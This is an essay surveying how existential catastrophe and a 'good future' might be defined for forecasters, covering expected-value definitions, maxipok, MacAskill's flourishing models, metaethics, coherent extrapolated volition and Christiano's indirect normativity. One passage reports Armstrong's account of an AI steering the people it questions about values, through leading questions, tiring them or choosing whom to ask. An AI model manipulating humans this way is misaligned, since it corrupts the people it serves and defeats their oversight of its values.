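The phrase "on the supposition that C happens" can mean two things, which Greaves separates with a case she calls *Secret lock-in*. A dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for almost everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime. In fact, powerful AI has made the regime permanent, but only the dictators' inner circle knows this. Let D be the event that everyone else finds out. Intuitively, the takeover was the catastrophe, and D only reveals that it is permanent.

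One way to suppose that D happens is to condition on it, which means discarding every possible future without D and rescaling the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1. Say people initially have a 10 percent credence that the regime is permanent. A permanent regime is worth 10 and recovery is worth 80, so the expected value is 73. D is the appearance of convincing evidence that the regime is permanent. It has a 50 percent chance of happening if the regime is permanent, and a 1 percent chance if it isn't, in which case the evidence is misleading. The futures with D then have a probability of 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05 with a permanent regime and 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009 without one. After conditioning, the regime is about 85 percent likely to be permanent, and the expected value is about 21. That is a loss of 72 percent, so if α is 50 percent, the appearance of the evidence is itself an existential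 catastrophe.

Counterfactual imaging avoids this result by considering how things would go if D came about and the past stayed the same. It moves the probability of each future without D to futures that have the same history but contain D. For example, the probability of a future with a fragile regime moves to one in which the regime is just as fragile but people come across misleading evidence. So although D is evidence of a permanent regime, the probability of one stays at 10 percent and the expected value at 73, unless the news itself does harm, for instance by making the resistance give up.

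The minister's question has the same ambiguity. Governments often adopt emergency measures because things are already going badly. A system that conditions on the government adopting the policy may therefore give a low probability of a good outcome even if the policy helps. To decide whether to adopt the policy, the minister needs the probability obtained by imaging.

Greaves prefers imaging too, but admits a difficulty. Once everyone knows that a takeover has happened and is permanent, their probabilities already reflect it, so supposing that it happened changes nothing, and the takeover no longer counts as a catastrophe. One reply is to use the probabilities from before the takeover. Another is to use objective chances instead of probabilities based on evidence. "Chance" here has its everyday sense, as when John F. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at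 "somewhere between one out of three and even". But such chances depend on whether one describes the world in terms of, for example, biology or politics, which Greaves considers an unhelpful complication.

### Lost potential

Most of the literature defines existential catastrophe by lost potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, probably the most cited, covers either the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord defines it as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

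Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes two possible meanings of "potential": the value of the best future still open to humanity, or the expected value of the future if humanity followed the best possible policy.

Greaves tests the best-future reading on a *Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch*, a global regime that people have about a 1 percent chance of overthrowing. The best future is still possible, so potential in this sense has not fallen, but the concept should clearly cover such a takeover. With the same values as before, the expected value under the regime is 0.01 × 80 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.7, far below the 80 of a free future. The best-policy reading removes the danger by definition because it assumes that humanity will follow the best policy. People fear permanent dictatorship because they don't expect humanity to do that. Greaves concludes that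 potential, properly understood, is just expected value.

The escape hatch example also shows that the loss is always measured as a fraction of the expected value remaining just before it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that if the last hope of escape later disappears, that is a second existential catastrophe. This is right if life under the regime is worth nothing, because the expected value then falls from 0.8 to 0. But if life under the regime is worth 10, the expected value falls only from 10.7 to 10, a much smaller fraction.

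In another of Greaves's cases, *Short-lived astronomical suffering*, a powerful sadist creates an enormous number of people this century and tortures them all their lives. They have no descendants, and after 2200 everything returns to normal. With enough victims, this loses as much expected value as extinction would. Greaves's preferred definition of existential catastrophe still excludes the case, because the definition requires a permanent loss of a large fraction of expected value. Her reason is practical, since the disasters that people actually worry about would lower the value of the whole future. That is sensible for focusing research, but it means that "no existential catastrophe" cannot define a good outcome, because hardly anyone would call an outcome good if it included the sadist's century.

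### Good turns

Cotton-Barratt and Ord also define an existential eucatastrophe, the reverse of an existential catastrophe, as an event after which there is much more expected value than before. They adapted the word from J. R. R. Tolkien's term for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. The origin of life on Earth was probably an existential eucatastrophe. They call the chance of such an event existential hope.

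Making a eucatastrophe more likely often amounts to making a catastrophe less likely. Suppose the future is worth 100 if a certain treaty succeeds and 10 if it breaks down, with extinction at 0. If both are equally likely, the expected value is 55, and success would raise it by 45 while breakdown would lower it by 45. Greaves identifies two conditions under which the equivalence fails. One is that the result is already nearly certain. If success has a probability of 95 percent, the expected value is 95.5. Success would raise it by only about 5 percent, too little to count as a eucatastrophe, but breakdown would still be a catastrophe because it would lower the expected value by about 90 percent.

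The other condition is that only one of the two possibilities is an event. For example, founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet is an event that might be a eucatastrophe, but never founding one doesn't happen at any particular time, so it is odd to call it a catastrophe.

### The circle

A more basic problem with definitions based on expected value is that they depend on the probabilities they are supposed to help estimate. To know which futures count as ruined, one must know the expected value of the future, and that requires the probabilities of all possible futures. Carlsmith notes that defining catastrophe as a drastic drop in expected value adds premises about how much value to expect now.

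This can make the answer misleading. We can see this by comparing the outlook under the policy with a much gloomier one, using the minister's four groups again and giving elite rule a value of 20.

| Group of outcomes | Value | Outlook under the policy | Gloomy outlook |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long, free and prosperous lives | 100 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Life about as good as today | 60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
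| Permanent rule by an elite | 20 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Collapse | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Expected value | | 58 | 22 |

In the gloomy outlook, elite rule would lower the expected value only from 22 to 20, so it no longer counts as a catastrophe. With α at 50 percent, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 70 percent in both columns, so someone who saw only that figure would miss that the expected value falls by more than half between them.

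Forecasters can avoid this circularity by fixing the list of ruined futures in advance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides existential catastrophe into extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent loss of human influence, and gives each its own probability. Forecasters can estimate these without first calculating the value of the whole future. But someone must still decide which futures belong on the list, and Greaves observes that people with different values or factual beliefs may think a descriptive definition covers the wrong cases.

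### Maximising the chance of an "OK outcome"

Bostrom also proposed a rule, maxipok, for acting on such a definition. Someone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. A minister follows this rule by asking for the probability of avoiding catastrophe under each policy and picking the policy with the highest probability.

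Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against Maxipok with an example in which terrorists' bioweapons give humanity a 1 percent chance of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove that risk but lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, making the future 5 percent less valuable at all times. If the future without such a government is worth 100 when humanity survives, the expected value is 99 without it and 95 with it. Following Maxipok would still mean choosing the government, because it removes the extinction risk.

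The paper splits the effect of any action x into two parts, where P is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, K is the expected value of the future if humanity does so, and b is a baseline action that achieves nothing:

change in expected value = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

For the world government, this gives 0.01 × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4. Under maxipok, only the gain of 1 counts.

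The rule works well if almost all futures are either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible, and no action can produce anything in between. Bostrom himself wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories". *Beyond Existential Risk* considers three reasons to expect such a split:

- Any reasonably good civilisation might improve until it is close to ideal. But an immortal dictator could know what is good and not care, or take steps never to find out.
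- Value might have an upper limit that most surviving civilisations would approach. But it is hard to believe that badness also has a limit, since ten times as many people in agony seems far worse, so futures could still range from neutral to horrific.
- The best use of resources might be so much better than any other that only futures devoted to it matter. But different groups could divide the resources of space. If a quarter went to the best use, the future would achieve about a quarter of its possible value.

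Uncertainty about these arguments also counts against the split, because averaging a two-peaked distribution with a spread-out one normally fills in the middle.

A commenter on the online post *Against Maxipok* objected that maxipok is only a heuristic, which cannot be true or false, and that the real target is the stronger claim that almost everyone pursuing the impartial good should adopt it. The objection is fair to Bostrom, who called maxipok a rule of thumb. But anyone using a rule of thumb has to notice when it doesn't apply, and the minister cannot tell this from a single probability of an OK outcome.

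### Surviving and flourishing

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) separates the two parts in a simple model. "Surviving" is the probability of avoiding a future of roughly zero value this century. "Flourishing" is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids that, as a share of the value of the best future it could feasibly achieve. Surviving in this sense requires more than staying alive. MacAskill noted in a forum comment that a 20 percent existential risk does not imply an 80 percent chance of survival, because people can live through an existential catastrophe.

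Suppose Surviving is 80 percent and Flourishing is 10 percent, which is close to what MacAskill believes. The expected value of the future is then their product, 8 percent of the best feasible value.

| Change | Calculation | Expected value | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.08 | |
| Perfect Surviving | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Perfect Flourishing | 0.8 × 1 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

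Perfecting Flourishing would add 36 times as much value as perfecting Surviving. Raising Flourishing from 10 to 12.5 percent would add as much value as removing all risk of catastrophe.

These figures show how much room there is for improvement, not how easy improvement would be. MacAskill thinks Flourishing is probably harder to influence, and claims only that work on it is roughly as high a priority as work on Surviving. The comparison also depends heavily on the 10 percent figure for Flourishing. If that figure were 90 percent, perfecting Surviving would gain 0.18 and perfecting Flourishing only 0.08.

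### Is a near-best future a narrow target?

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse defend the low figure by arguing that only a small range of futures comes close to the best. They define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They give it a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0. A near-best future, or eutopia, has a value of at least 0.9, and a mostly-great one has a value of at least 0.5. A future has a value of 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a 50-50 gamble between a best feasible future and extinction.

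By this measure, a future can seem wonderful and still score badly. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion happy, free people, with no war and hardly any suffering among animals or digital beings. This civilisation uses only one solar system, so it might still fall far short if value increases with the size of civilisation. Other futures could look just as good to most of their inhabitants but treat digital minds badly, or pursue only happiness when knowledge and friendship also matter.

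One of their models treats the value of the future as the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, each factor averages 0.5, but the expected value of the future is only 1/32, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile has a value of 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile has a value of about 0.48. Only about 1.5 percent of futures reach half the 99.9th-percentile value.

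This result depends heavily on the factors being independent. If all five were always equal, for example because good institutions improve everything together, the expected value would be 1/6, and about 13 percent of futures would reach half the value of one at the 99.9th percentile. Such futures would still be fairly uncommon, but much more common than if the factors were independent.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also ask which views of value make the target narrow.

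| How value works | What a mostly-great future needs | Target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It grows in proportion to resources, without limit | Most reachable resources, put to nearly the best use | Narrow |
| The value of the whole universe has a limit | Much the same | Narrow |
| Humanity's contribution has a low limit, with good and bad added up separately | Almost nothing bad anywhere | Narrow |
| Humanity's contribution has a low limit, with bad subtracted from good first | A modest surplus of good | Wide |

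On the proportional view, a perfect civilisation confined to the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Limiting the total value of the universe makes little difference, because the universe is probably so large that humanity's share is tiny, and within that share value would still grow almost proportionally.

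Size matters less if humanity's own contribution has a low limit. But suppose a single thriving solar system gets more than halfway to that limit, and bad things count in the same way towards a limit of their own. If a civilisation spread across 10²² stars devotes one part in 10²² of its resources to bad ends, it produces a solar system's worth of bad. That is more than half the limit on the bad side, so the future's value stays below 0.5 however good the rest is.

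Subtracting the bad from the good first avoids this but has another odd result. A future with millions of galaxies of suffering, exactly offset by good elsewhere, would be worth as little as extinction, and adding one happy solar system would make it mostly great. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this implausible. They may be right, but Arrhenius's theorems show that every complete ranking of populations has some unwelcome implication, so one odd result is weak grounds for dismissing the main view on which many different futures would count as mostly great. MacAskill and Moorhouse also mostly set aside views that leave some futures unranked, such as Eckersley's.

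Someone unsure which view is right could average the views' scores, but the result depends on how they match the scales. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider an example with equal credence in three views, on which the common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8. The average is 0.53, just enough for it to count as mostly great. That calculation assumes the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most plausible ways of matching the scales make the gap larger on the view without a limit, which pulls the average towards that view's score of 0.0001.

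### The case for liberal institutions

In *Liberalism Forever*, a reply published in August 2026, Goldstein and Salib argue that writers on the far future spend too much effort describing the best outcomes and too little on the institutions that steer societies. Karl Marx saw real dangers in early industry, such as falling wages and concentrated wealth, and predicted a crisis. They argue that his prediction was wrong because markets and democracy adapted in ways nobody could have foreseen, and they expect the same institutions to cope with advanced AI and the settlement of space.

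MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that groups who want as many resources as possible, and don't mind waiting, would have nothing to trade, so whoever claims space first would keep it. Goldstein and Salib answer that trade can increase the total resources available. One civilisation might specialise in propulsion and another in turning matter into computers. Both would gain from cooperating, because each year of delay puts more of the universe permanently out of reach. Goldstein and Salib are also sceptical of permanent lock-in. One prominent argument for it assumes a single institution with uncontested military and economic dominance. No such institution has ever existed, and elections and the separation of powers help to prevent one.

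None of this shows that a wide range of futures would hold most of the possible value. Goldstein and Salib favour futures with far more, and far richer, beings than the common-sense utopia, and say that liberalism would still be the best choice if it achieved only 10 percent of what is physically possible and nothing else did better. Their case for markets also relies on measuring welfare by whether people get what they want. They concede that if welfare consists of pleasure or friendship, efficient markets could systematically fail to provide it. On such views, liberal institutions might run smoothly for millions of years and still produce a small fraction of the possible value.

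Their strongest objection is to using any threshold at all. They direct it at MacAskill's idea of viatopia, an intermediate state from which society can steer itself to a near-best future, but it also applies to a mostly-great outcome. Suppose a small group with good morals could seize power and end democracy, with a 20 percent chance of achieving half of all possible value and an 80 percent chance of achieving none. Preserving democracy would achieve 45 percent for certain. The expected value is 10 percent of the maximum for the coup and 45 percent for democracy. But a minister who considered only the probability of achieving at least half of all possible value would favor the coup, because that probability is 20 percent for the coup and zero for democracy.

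## Whether there is a fact to estimate, and defining the good by a procedure

A probability is always the probability that something is true. When a forecaster puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70 percent, it will either rain or stay dry. "The outcome will be good" may not be true or false in the same way. Every definition so far has relied on someone giving each future a value, such as 40 for permanent rule by an elite, and it is not obvious that there is any fact about what that value is. If there isn't, the minister's system may have nothing to estimate.

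Philosophers disagree about what people are doing when they call an outcome good. Even someone who rejects moral facts can treat the question in the last row of the table as factual.

| View | What "this outcome is good" does | What a credence in it is about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral realism | States a fact that holds whatever anyone thinks | That fact |
| Subjectivism | States that a person or group favours the outcome | The psychology of that person or group |
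| Expressivism | Expresses approval of the outcome | Disputed |
| Definition by a procedure | States that certain people would endorse the outcome after a certain process of reflection | The result of that process |

### What "good" might mean

If moral realism is true, whether elite rule would be bad does not depend on anyone's opinion. Bykvist, Björkholm and Olson (2020), in *Quasi-realism and normative certitude*, observe that people can be more or less certain that euthanasia is permissible, just as they can be more or less certain that there is extraterrestrial life. For a realist, both credences are about facts that people have yet to establish. Astronomers may one day find life elsewhere, but nobody has a list of correct moral answers to compare with an AI system's answers, so nobody can show that its moral credences are calibrated.

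On the simplest form of subjectivism, one outcome is better than another if the speaker prefers it. A credence that the outcome will be good is then a credence that the world will turn out the way the speaker prefers, which is an ordinary empirical matter. But the question changes with the person asking, so the system could tell the minister 70 percent and the leader of the opposition 40 percent and be right both times. In a group version, "good" means what the citizens favour, so everyone asks the same question, but answering it requires a rule for combining different citizens' preferences.

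As Gamester (2025) explains in *Expressivism and moral vagueness*, expressivists think a sentence like "elite rule is bad" expresses a practical attitude, such as disapproval, and that moral judgements serve to move people to act rather than to represent the world. On this view, the sentence has no probability to estimate, just as "Down with elite rule!" cannot be 70 percent likely.

Most expressivists today want to say that moral claims can be true. They usually rely on a thin notion of truth, on which calling "elite rule is bad" true is just another way of saying that elite rule is bad. This lets them talk about moral truth without giving up expressivism, but it doesn't add a further fact for a probability to be about. Someone who is 70 percent confident that the sentence is true is 70 percent confident that elite rule is bad, and expressivists still have to explain what this confidence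 is.

### Certainty and strength of feeling

In 2002 the philosopher Michael Smith argued that expressivists cannot explain moral uncertainty. *Metaethical Implications* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) reports that Lars Bergström had made the same argument in a textbook in 1990. People can be more or less certain of a moral judgement. They can also think that more or less is at stake, which Smith calls importance. Their judgement can also be more or less robust, meaning able to survive new information and reflection. A judgement can be high in one of these respects and low in another. Someone may be almost certain that bodily pleasure is moderately valuable, and have only a slight belief that living autonomously is enormously valuable. A person who takes a firm new opinion from every newspaper is certain each time, but none of the opinions is robust.

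Desires vary in strength and in stability. If the strength of a desire is the importance of the judgement, and its stability is the judgement's robustness, no feature of the desire is left to be the judgement's certainty. That would be a serious problem for anyone calculating expected values. If a future is otherwise worth nothing, a 90 percent credence that it is worth 10 and a 10 percent credence that it is worth 90 both contribute 9 to the expected value, but they are different states of mind, and new arguments should affect them differently.

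One reply identifies certainty with the strength of a desire to have a desire. MacAskill and colleagues object that if a demon threatened to harm your family unless you desired to keep your promises, you would badly want to have that desire without being any surer that you ought to keep them. Another reply treats a moral judgment as approval combined with a belief, so that certainty can be the strength of the belief. On this account, a utilitarian who judges vegetarianism right approves of whatever increases happiness and believes that vegetarianism does. But this covers only doubts about the effects of vegetarianism, not doubts about whether happiness is what matters.

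The expressivist Michael Ridge once tried to fill that gap by measuring moral certainty partly by how much a person wants to do what an ideal adviser would approve of, relative to the person's other desires. In *Expressivism and Moral Certitude* (2009), Bykvist and Olson raised objections that persuaded him to seek a different account. Desires have no maximum strength, so nothing on his measure corresponds to complete certainty. Falling in love would also make people less certain of all their moral views, because the new desire would make the old ones relatively weaker.

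Ridge's newer reply, in *Normative certitude for expressivists* (2018), is better, and it no longer looks for certainty inside the individual desire. Philosophers commonly measure ordinary credences by what people would stake on a claim, and Ridge says that moral credences work the same way if stakes include everything a person cares about, not only money. A single choice does not separate certainty from importance. For example, someone who pays slightly more for food grown without insecticide may be fairly sure that insects matter a little, or may think there is a small chance that they matter a lot. But Frank Ramsey proved that if a person's preferences among gambles are consistent enough, one can represent them with one set of numbers for probabilities and another for values, so certainty belongs to the whole pattern of choices.

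But a bet also needs some way of being won, and no event will ever settle a bet on the total view of population ethics. The philosopher James Dreier, who suggested Ridge's idea in passing in a blog discussion, thought realists and expressivists were equally unable to solve this problem. Ridge thinks both can do better. If Dreier is right that both face the problem equally, Smith's argument gives little reason to prefer realism, although Bykvist and colleagues still called the argument a difficult challenge two years after Ridge's paper. Even if Ridge succeeds completely, a moral credence of 0.7 would describe how someone is disposed to choose, but the minister wanted to know what the evidence supports.

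### Asking what people would endorse

Expressivists also need to make sense of the thought "I might be wrong about this." Gamester says they typically explain it by what the person would believe in better circumstances, such as with more information or more coherent views. This suggests a definition that people can use whatever they think about moral facts: an outcome is good if certain people would endorse it after a certain process of reflection. There is a fact about whether they would, or at least a definite chance that they would if their reflection depends partly on luck.

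Ideal-observer theories take this form. Roderick Firth's version, from 1952, describes an observer who knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them vividly, and is impartial, calm and consistent, but is otherwise a normal person. An outcome is good if this observer would approve of it. Other philosophers use an improved version of each individual. James Lenman's example is a fully informed and clever version of the person making the judgement. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano writes the idea as a utility function, which gives every possible world w a number:

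U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection

The description of the ideal judge must contain no moral words, because people who disagree about what is good will also disagree about who is "fair" or "wise". But MacAskill and colleagues object to Lenman that, if the description is purely factual, I can be certain that a clever, fully informed version of me would approve of something and still doubt that it is right. The uncertainty that remains in Lenman's account is about psychology, not about which moral view is right (moral uncertainty).

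This is a strong criticism of a theory of moral judgement. But for someone who wants a probability, it describes the main attraction, because evidence can at least bear on a question about psychology. Arbital, a website that explains ideas about AI, goes further in *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* and presents a definition of this kind as an account of what "right" means. The minister doesn't need to accept that account and can just stipulate what the number will measure, so long as everyone who hears "70 percent" knows that it is the chance that certain imaginary people would approve.

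### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a reflection process for the whole of humanity, as a goal for a very powerful AI. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is in box B. Fred has decided on A, but in another sense he wants B, and Yudkowsky calls what he wants in this sense his volition. The proposal is to work out the volition of humankind by extrapolating what people would want under four changes:

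- They know more, as when Fred learns where the diamond is.
- They think faster or better. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would, after another week of thought, prefer a simpler way.
- They are more the people they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, his volition does not include killing Steve.
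- They have grown up further together. The extrapolation includes people's influence on each other, because nobody forms their values alone in a padded cell.

The result may be unclear in several ways. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for cases where a person's volition is unpredictable, and "muddle" for cases where it contradicts itself, as when someone would reject a banana if given one and complain if not. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now, ranging from a volition they would readily agree with to one they would find incomprehensible.

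The extrapolated wishes of different people must also cohere, and a majority vote does not decide whether they do. A strong, clear preference among 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60 percent. Yudkowsky also makes it easier to block something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our very distant future selves would greatly value cheesecake, for reasons we cannot follow. That is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying all the cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now. If humanity's volition is too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop rather than guess.

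If there may be no fact to estimate, a single probability is ambiguous. Suppose the minister's system puts the chance that humanity's extrapolated volition favours a certain future at 50 percent. The other 50 percent might be the chance that it opposes that future, or the chance that people's wishes never cohere enough to settle the matter. A minister could reasonably proceed in the second case but not in the first, so the system would need to report separate probabilities for favour, opposition and no settled answer.

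Coherent extrapolated volition is also far from an exact definition. Yudkowsky calls the central step, which turns a model of Fred's mind into Fred's volition, "something complicated". Partway through the essay, he decides that the rules on coherence belong in a description of a nice place to live, not in the starting procedure, because a built-in need for compromise would make the procedure hard to improve later. He wanted the AI to start with a satisfactory definition and use it to find out which definition people would prefer. A request for a probability needs to specify whether it refers to the starting definition or the one people would prefer.

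### A target that nobody can compute

"Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying an AI's goal through a process that will work out what the goal should be, instead of writing it down directly. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to specify such a goal exactly. He thought the result was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction, though he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

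The definition has the following steps:

1. Record detailed measurements of one person's brain, and let H be the mathematical model that best explains the data.
2. Let T be an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory. A programming language with no memory limit would do as a description.
3. Consider what would happen if H could use T for as long as it liked. H could create pleasant surroundings and a community of other simulated people, and they could do as much philosophy and science as they needed.
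4. Let U be the number that H and its community finally produce. The AI's goal is to make U as high as possible.

U can depend on what happens in the real world because the simulated community could work out what the AI is doing there and set the number accordingly. For the minister's purpose, one could change the last step so that the community receives a description of a future and returns "good" or "not good".

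Nobody could run this process, but it still has a definite result. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares U to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which is easy to define but impossible to count. People can still assign sensible probabilities to such things. Someone who has not looked up the trillionth digit of pi should think there is about a 10% chance that it is a 7. An AI could likewise reason about U without calculating it. If we suspect that the simulated community would condemn torture, an AI that reasons as well as we do should suspect it too.

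The comparison with primes offers only limited reassurance. Mathematicians have a theorem that estimates the number of primes below a very large limit with a tiny relative error, and anyone can test it on limits low enough for the primes to be counted. No such theorem exists for H, and nobody has completed a smaller version of endless reflection against which to test an estimate.

A commenter on Christiano's *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* (2012) argued that an exact definition of U does not guarantee that anyone can estimate it. Suppose the definition replaces the brain measurements with a cryptographic hash of them, a short code that anyone can compute from the data but nobody can feasibly reverse. Since T has unlimited time, the definition could add a step that recovers the data by trying every possibility, and U would be exactly the same number. Yet an AI that had only this definition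 could not work out whether torturing someone would lower U. The reply in the discussion was that the AI could borrow the models that humans have of each other, or ask people. That seems right for today's language models, which have learned a great deal about people from text. But their estimates of U would then come mainly from what people already say about good and bad futures, and hardly at all from the exact definition.

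*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that Christiano has formalised how to hand the problem safely to simulated humans, but not how anyone's values develop through reflection. Christiano intended something like this, writing that people under threat of catastrophe should avoid dying and leave the philosophy to someone with more time. But an estimator's answer depends on how values develop, which he left out.

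### Where the reflection starts and how it could go wrong

Yudkowsky's process of reflection starts from everyone alive when it begins, with no extra weight for the programmers. Future generations and chimpanzees get no direct vote and count only as far as living humans would want them to. Christiano's process starts from a single brain. A commenter pointed out that if that person proved selfish on reflection, the simulated community might direct the AI to benefit itself and neglect the biological humans outside.

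Reflection may also change a person so much that their original values disappear. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who cares about hunting well and becoming chief with a computer scientist who cares about a puzzle in the mathematics of cellular automata. If learning enough would turn the hunter-gatherer into the scientist, it is unclear in what sense the scientist's verdict is what the hunter-gatherer wanted. Yudkowsky warned against politicians who would use this kind of reasoning. He wrote that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition. A minister who answers protesters with "there is a 70 percent chance that you would endorse this on reflection" would be making the same kind of claim.

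The order in which people hear the arguments can also matter. The majority preferences of Ann, Bob and Carla form a cycle: open over secure, secure over equal, and equal over open. Suppose they discuss two of the societies, drop the one that the majority likes less, and compare the other with the third. Equal wins if they start with open and secure, open wins if they start with secure and equal, and secure wins if they start with equal and open. The society left until last always wins, so what the three would choose after discussion is undefined until someone sets the order.

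An AI that carries out the procedure might influence its result. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes how an AI that learns its values by questioning people could steer their answers. It could choose whom to ask, wait until they are tired, or use leading questions and ambiguous words. An AI that only imagines people's reflection has even more freedom, because nobody is present to notice a leading question.

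Reflection can also go badly. Another commenter on Christiano's post imagined someone shut in a box for life with one moral question. That person might grow resentful, become mentally ill after the first ten years, and give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that people with an unlimited computer would first make themselves comfortable and find company, but he conceded that other things could change their values. For example, anyone who found an infinitely powerful computer would soon realise they were in a hypothetical situation, and might come to care more about hypothetical people.

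If "good" just means whatever the process produces, the spiteful prisoner's answer is correct by definition. Making an exception for cases where the process goes wrong requires a separate standard for "wrong", which the definition was meant to avoid. Yudkowsky proposes letting the extrapolated people judge the process too, and replacing it or shutting it down if they would object to it. That would catch mistakes they can recognise, but not a mistake that also changed their view of the process.

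### Whether reflection leads people to the same place

A procedural definition would be much less arbitrary if the starting point did not affect the outcome. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, argues that it probably would. They ask whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and want to act on it.

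People with very different outlooks already agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, which is one reason for optimism, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks welfare is pleasure and someone who thinks it is getting what you want both favour curing diseases. With far more advanced technology, the first might aim for a state of undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires left to satisfy, which the second might find worthless. Some of today's agreement also reflects pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, after its president reported a revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

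People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so their present agreement is weak evidence that they would still agree after much more of it. Forethought compares them to walkers who set out from the same spot in directions that differ by five degrees. The walkers are less than a metre apart after 10 metres, but 14 kilometres apart after 100 miles. The comparison doesn't establish that people's views will diverge, since even walkers who start far apart will meet if they all go downhill into the same valley. The dispute is about whether moral reflection would similarly lead people to the same views.

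Moorhouse and MacAskill question whether past moral progress shows that history tends towards the right values. Modern people are bound to think that history has moved towards the right values, because they hold the values it moved towards. History could also have gone differently, if a different country had industrialised first or a different side had won the Second World War. And where there was real progress, it often came from people who protested on their own behalf, which chickens and people who do not yet exist cannot do.

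AI advisers might bring people closer to agreement. They could correct factual mistakes and errors of logic, which may be behind much of today's disagreement, and give everyone the equivalent of millions of years of thought. This seems the best argument for convergence, and Forethought gives it some weight. But people who make no mistakes can still start from different intuitions and trust different ways of reflecting. Many may also refuse to follow an idealised self whose views seem alien to them.

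Forethought's main argument applies whether or not moral realism is true. If realism is true, the correct view may be so strange that people who learned it would not act on it, or would prefer not to learn it. If realism is false, nothing leads everyone's reflection to exactly the same view, and there are many "free parameters" on which they could differ. Even two classical utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are the most pleasant and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. The process of reflection has free parameters too, such as how much weight to give simple theories over strong intuitions. Suppose there are ten free parameters, and two people have a 90 percent chance of agreeing on each, independently of the others. The chance that they agree on all ten is about 35 percent, and with 50 parameters the chance of full agreement falls to about 0.5 percent.

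These arguments are strong against the hope that everyone will eventually want the same best future, but weaker against using reflection to define what a forecaster should estimate. An estimate doesn't require anyone to act on the outcome of their reflection, so doubts about motivation are irrelevant. It may not require agreement on fine details either. The two utilitarians would disagree about what to do with a galaxy, but both would presumably condemn a collapse of civilisation that left nothing in its place. A procedural definition is therefore likely to give similar results from different starting points about whether a future is terrible, but different results about whether it is close to the best possible.

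Some futures might also satisfy several groups. Forethought describes a deal in which people with common-sense values get the Milky Way and total utilitarians get every other reachable galaxy. Both groups would consider the result close to ideal, so a forecaster could call it good without knowing whose reflection to trust. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this kind of trade is the most likely route to a mostly-great future. Because of considerations like these, MacAskill raised his estimate of the future's expected value, given survival, from under 1 percent to between 5 and 10 percent of what it could be.

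### Aiming for a good place to decide from

Another response is to leave open which outcome is good and ask what position humanity should be in when it chooses. Christiano's later work leans toward this approach. According to *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, about the Alignment Research Center he founded, AI should give people the time and safety to figure out what they want and keep their options open, without replacing their deliberation.

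The viatopia that Goldstein and Salib criticised is a position of this kind. MacAskill sets out the idea in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), which leaves open what the eventual near-best future would look like. He suggests that a society can seek things that are useful whatever it ends up aiming for, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe, much as a teenager who has no idea what to do in life can still know that a good education will help. The society should also keep many futures possible and help better arguments win out over time. One candidate for viatopia is the "long reflection", a stable period in which people are safe and debate what a flourishing society would be.

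MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism, which picks an ideal society and aims for it, and with solving urgent problems one at a time. Past utopias often look appalling to later generations. Someone who only solves problems one at a time has no way to decide, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to make it safer.

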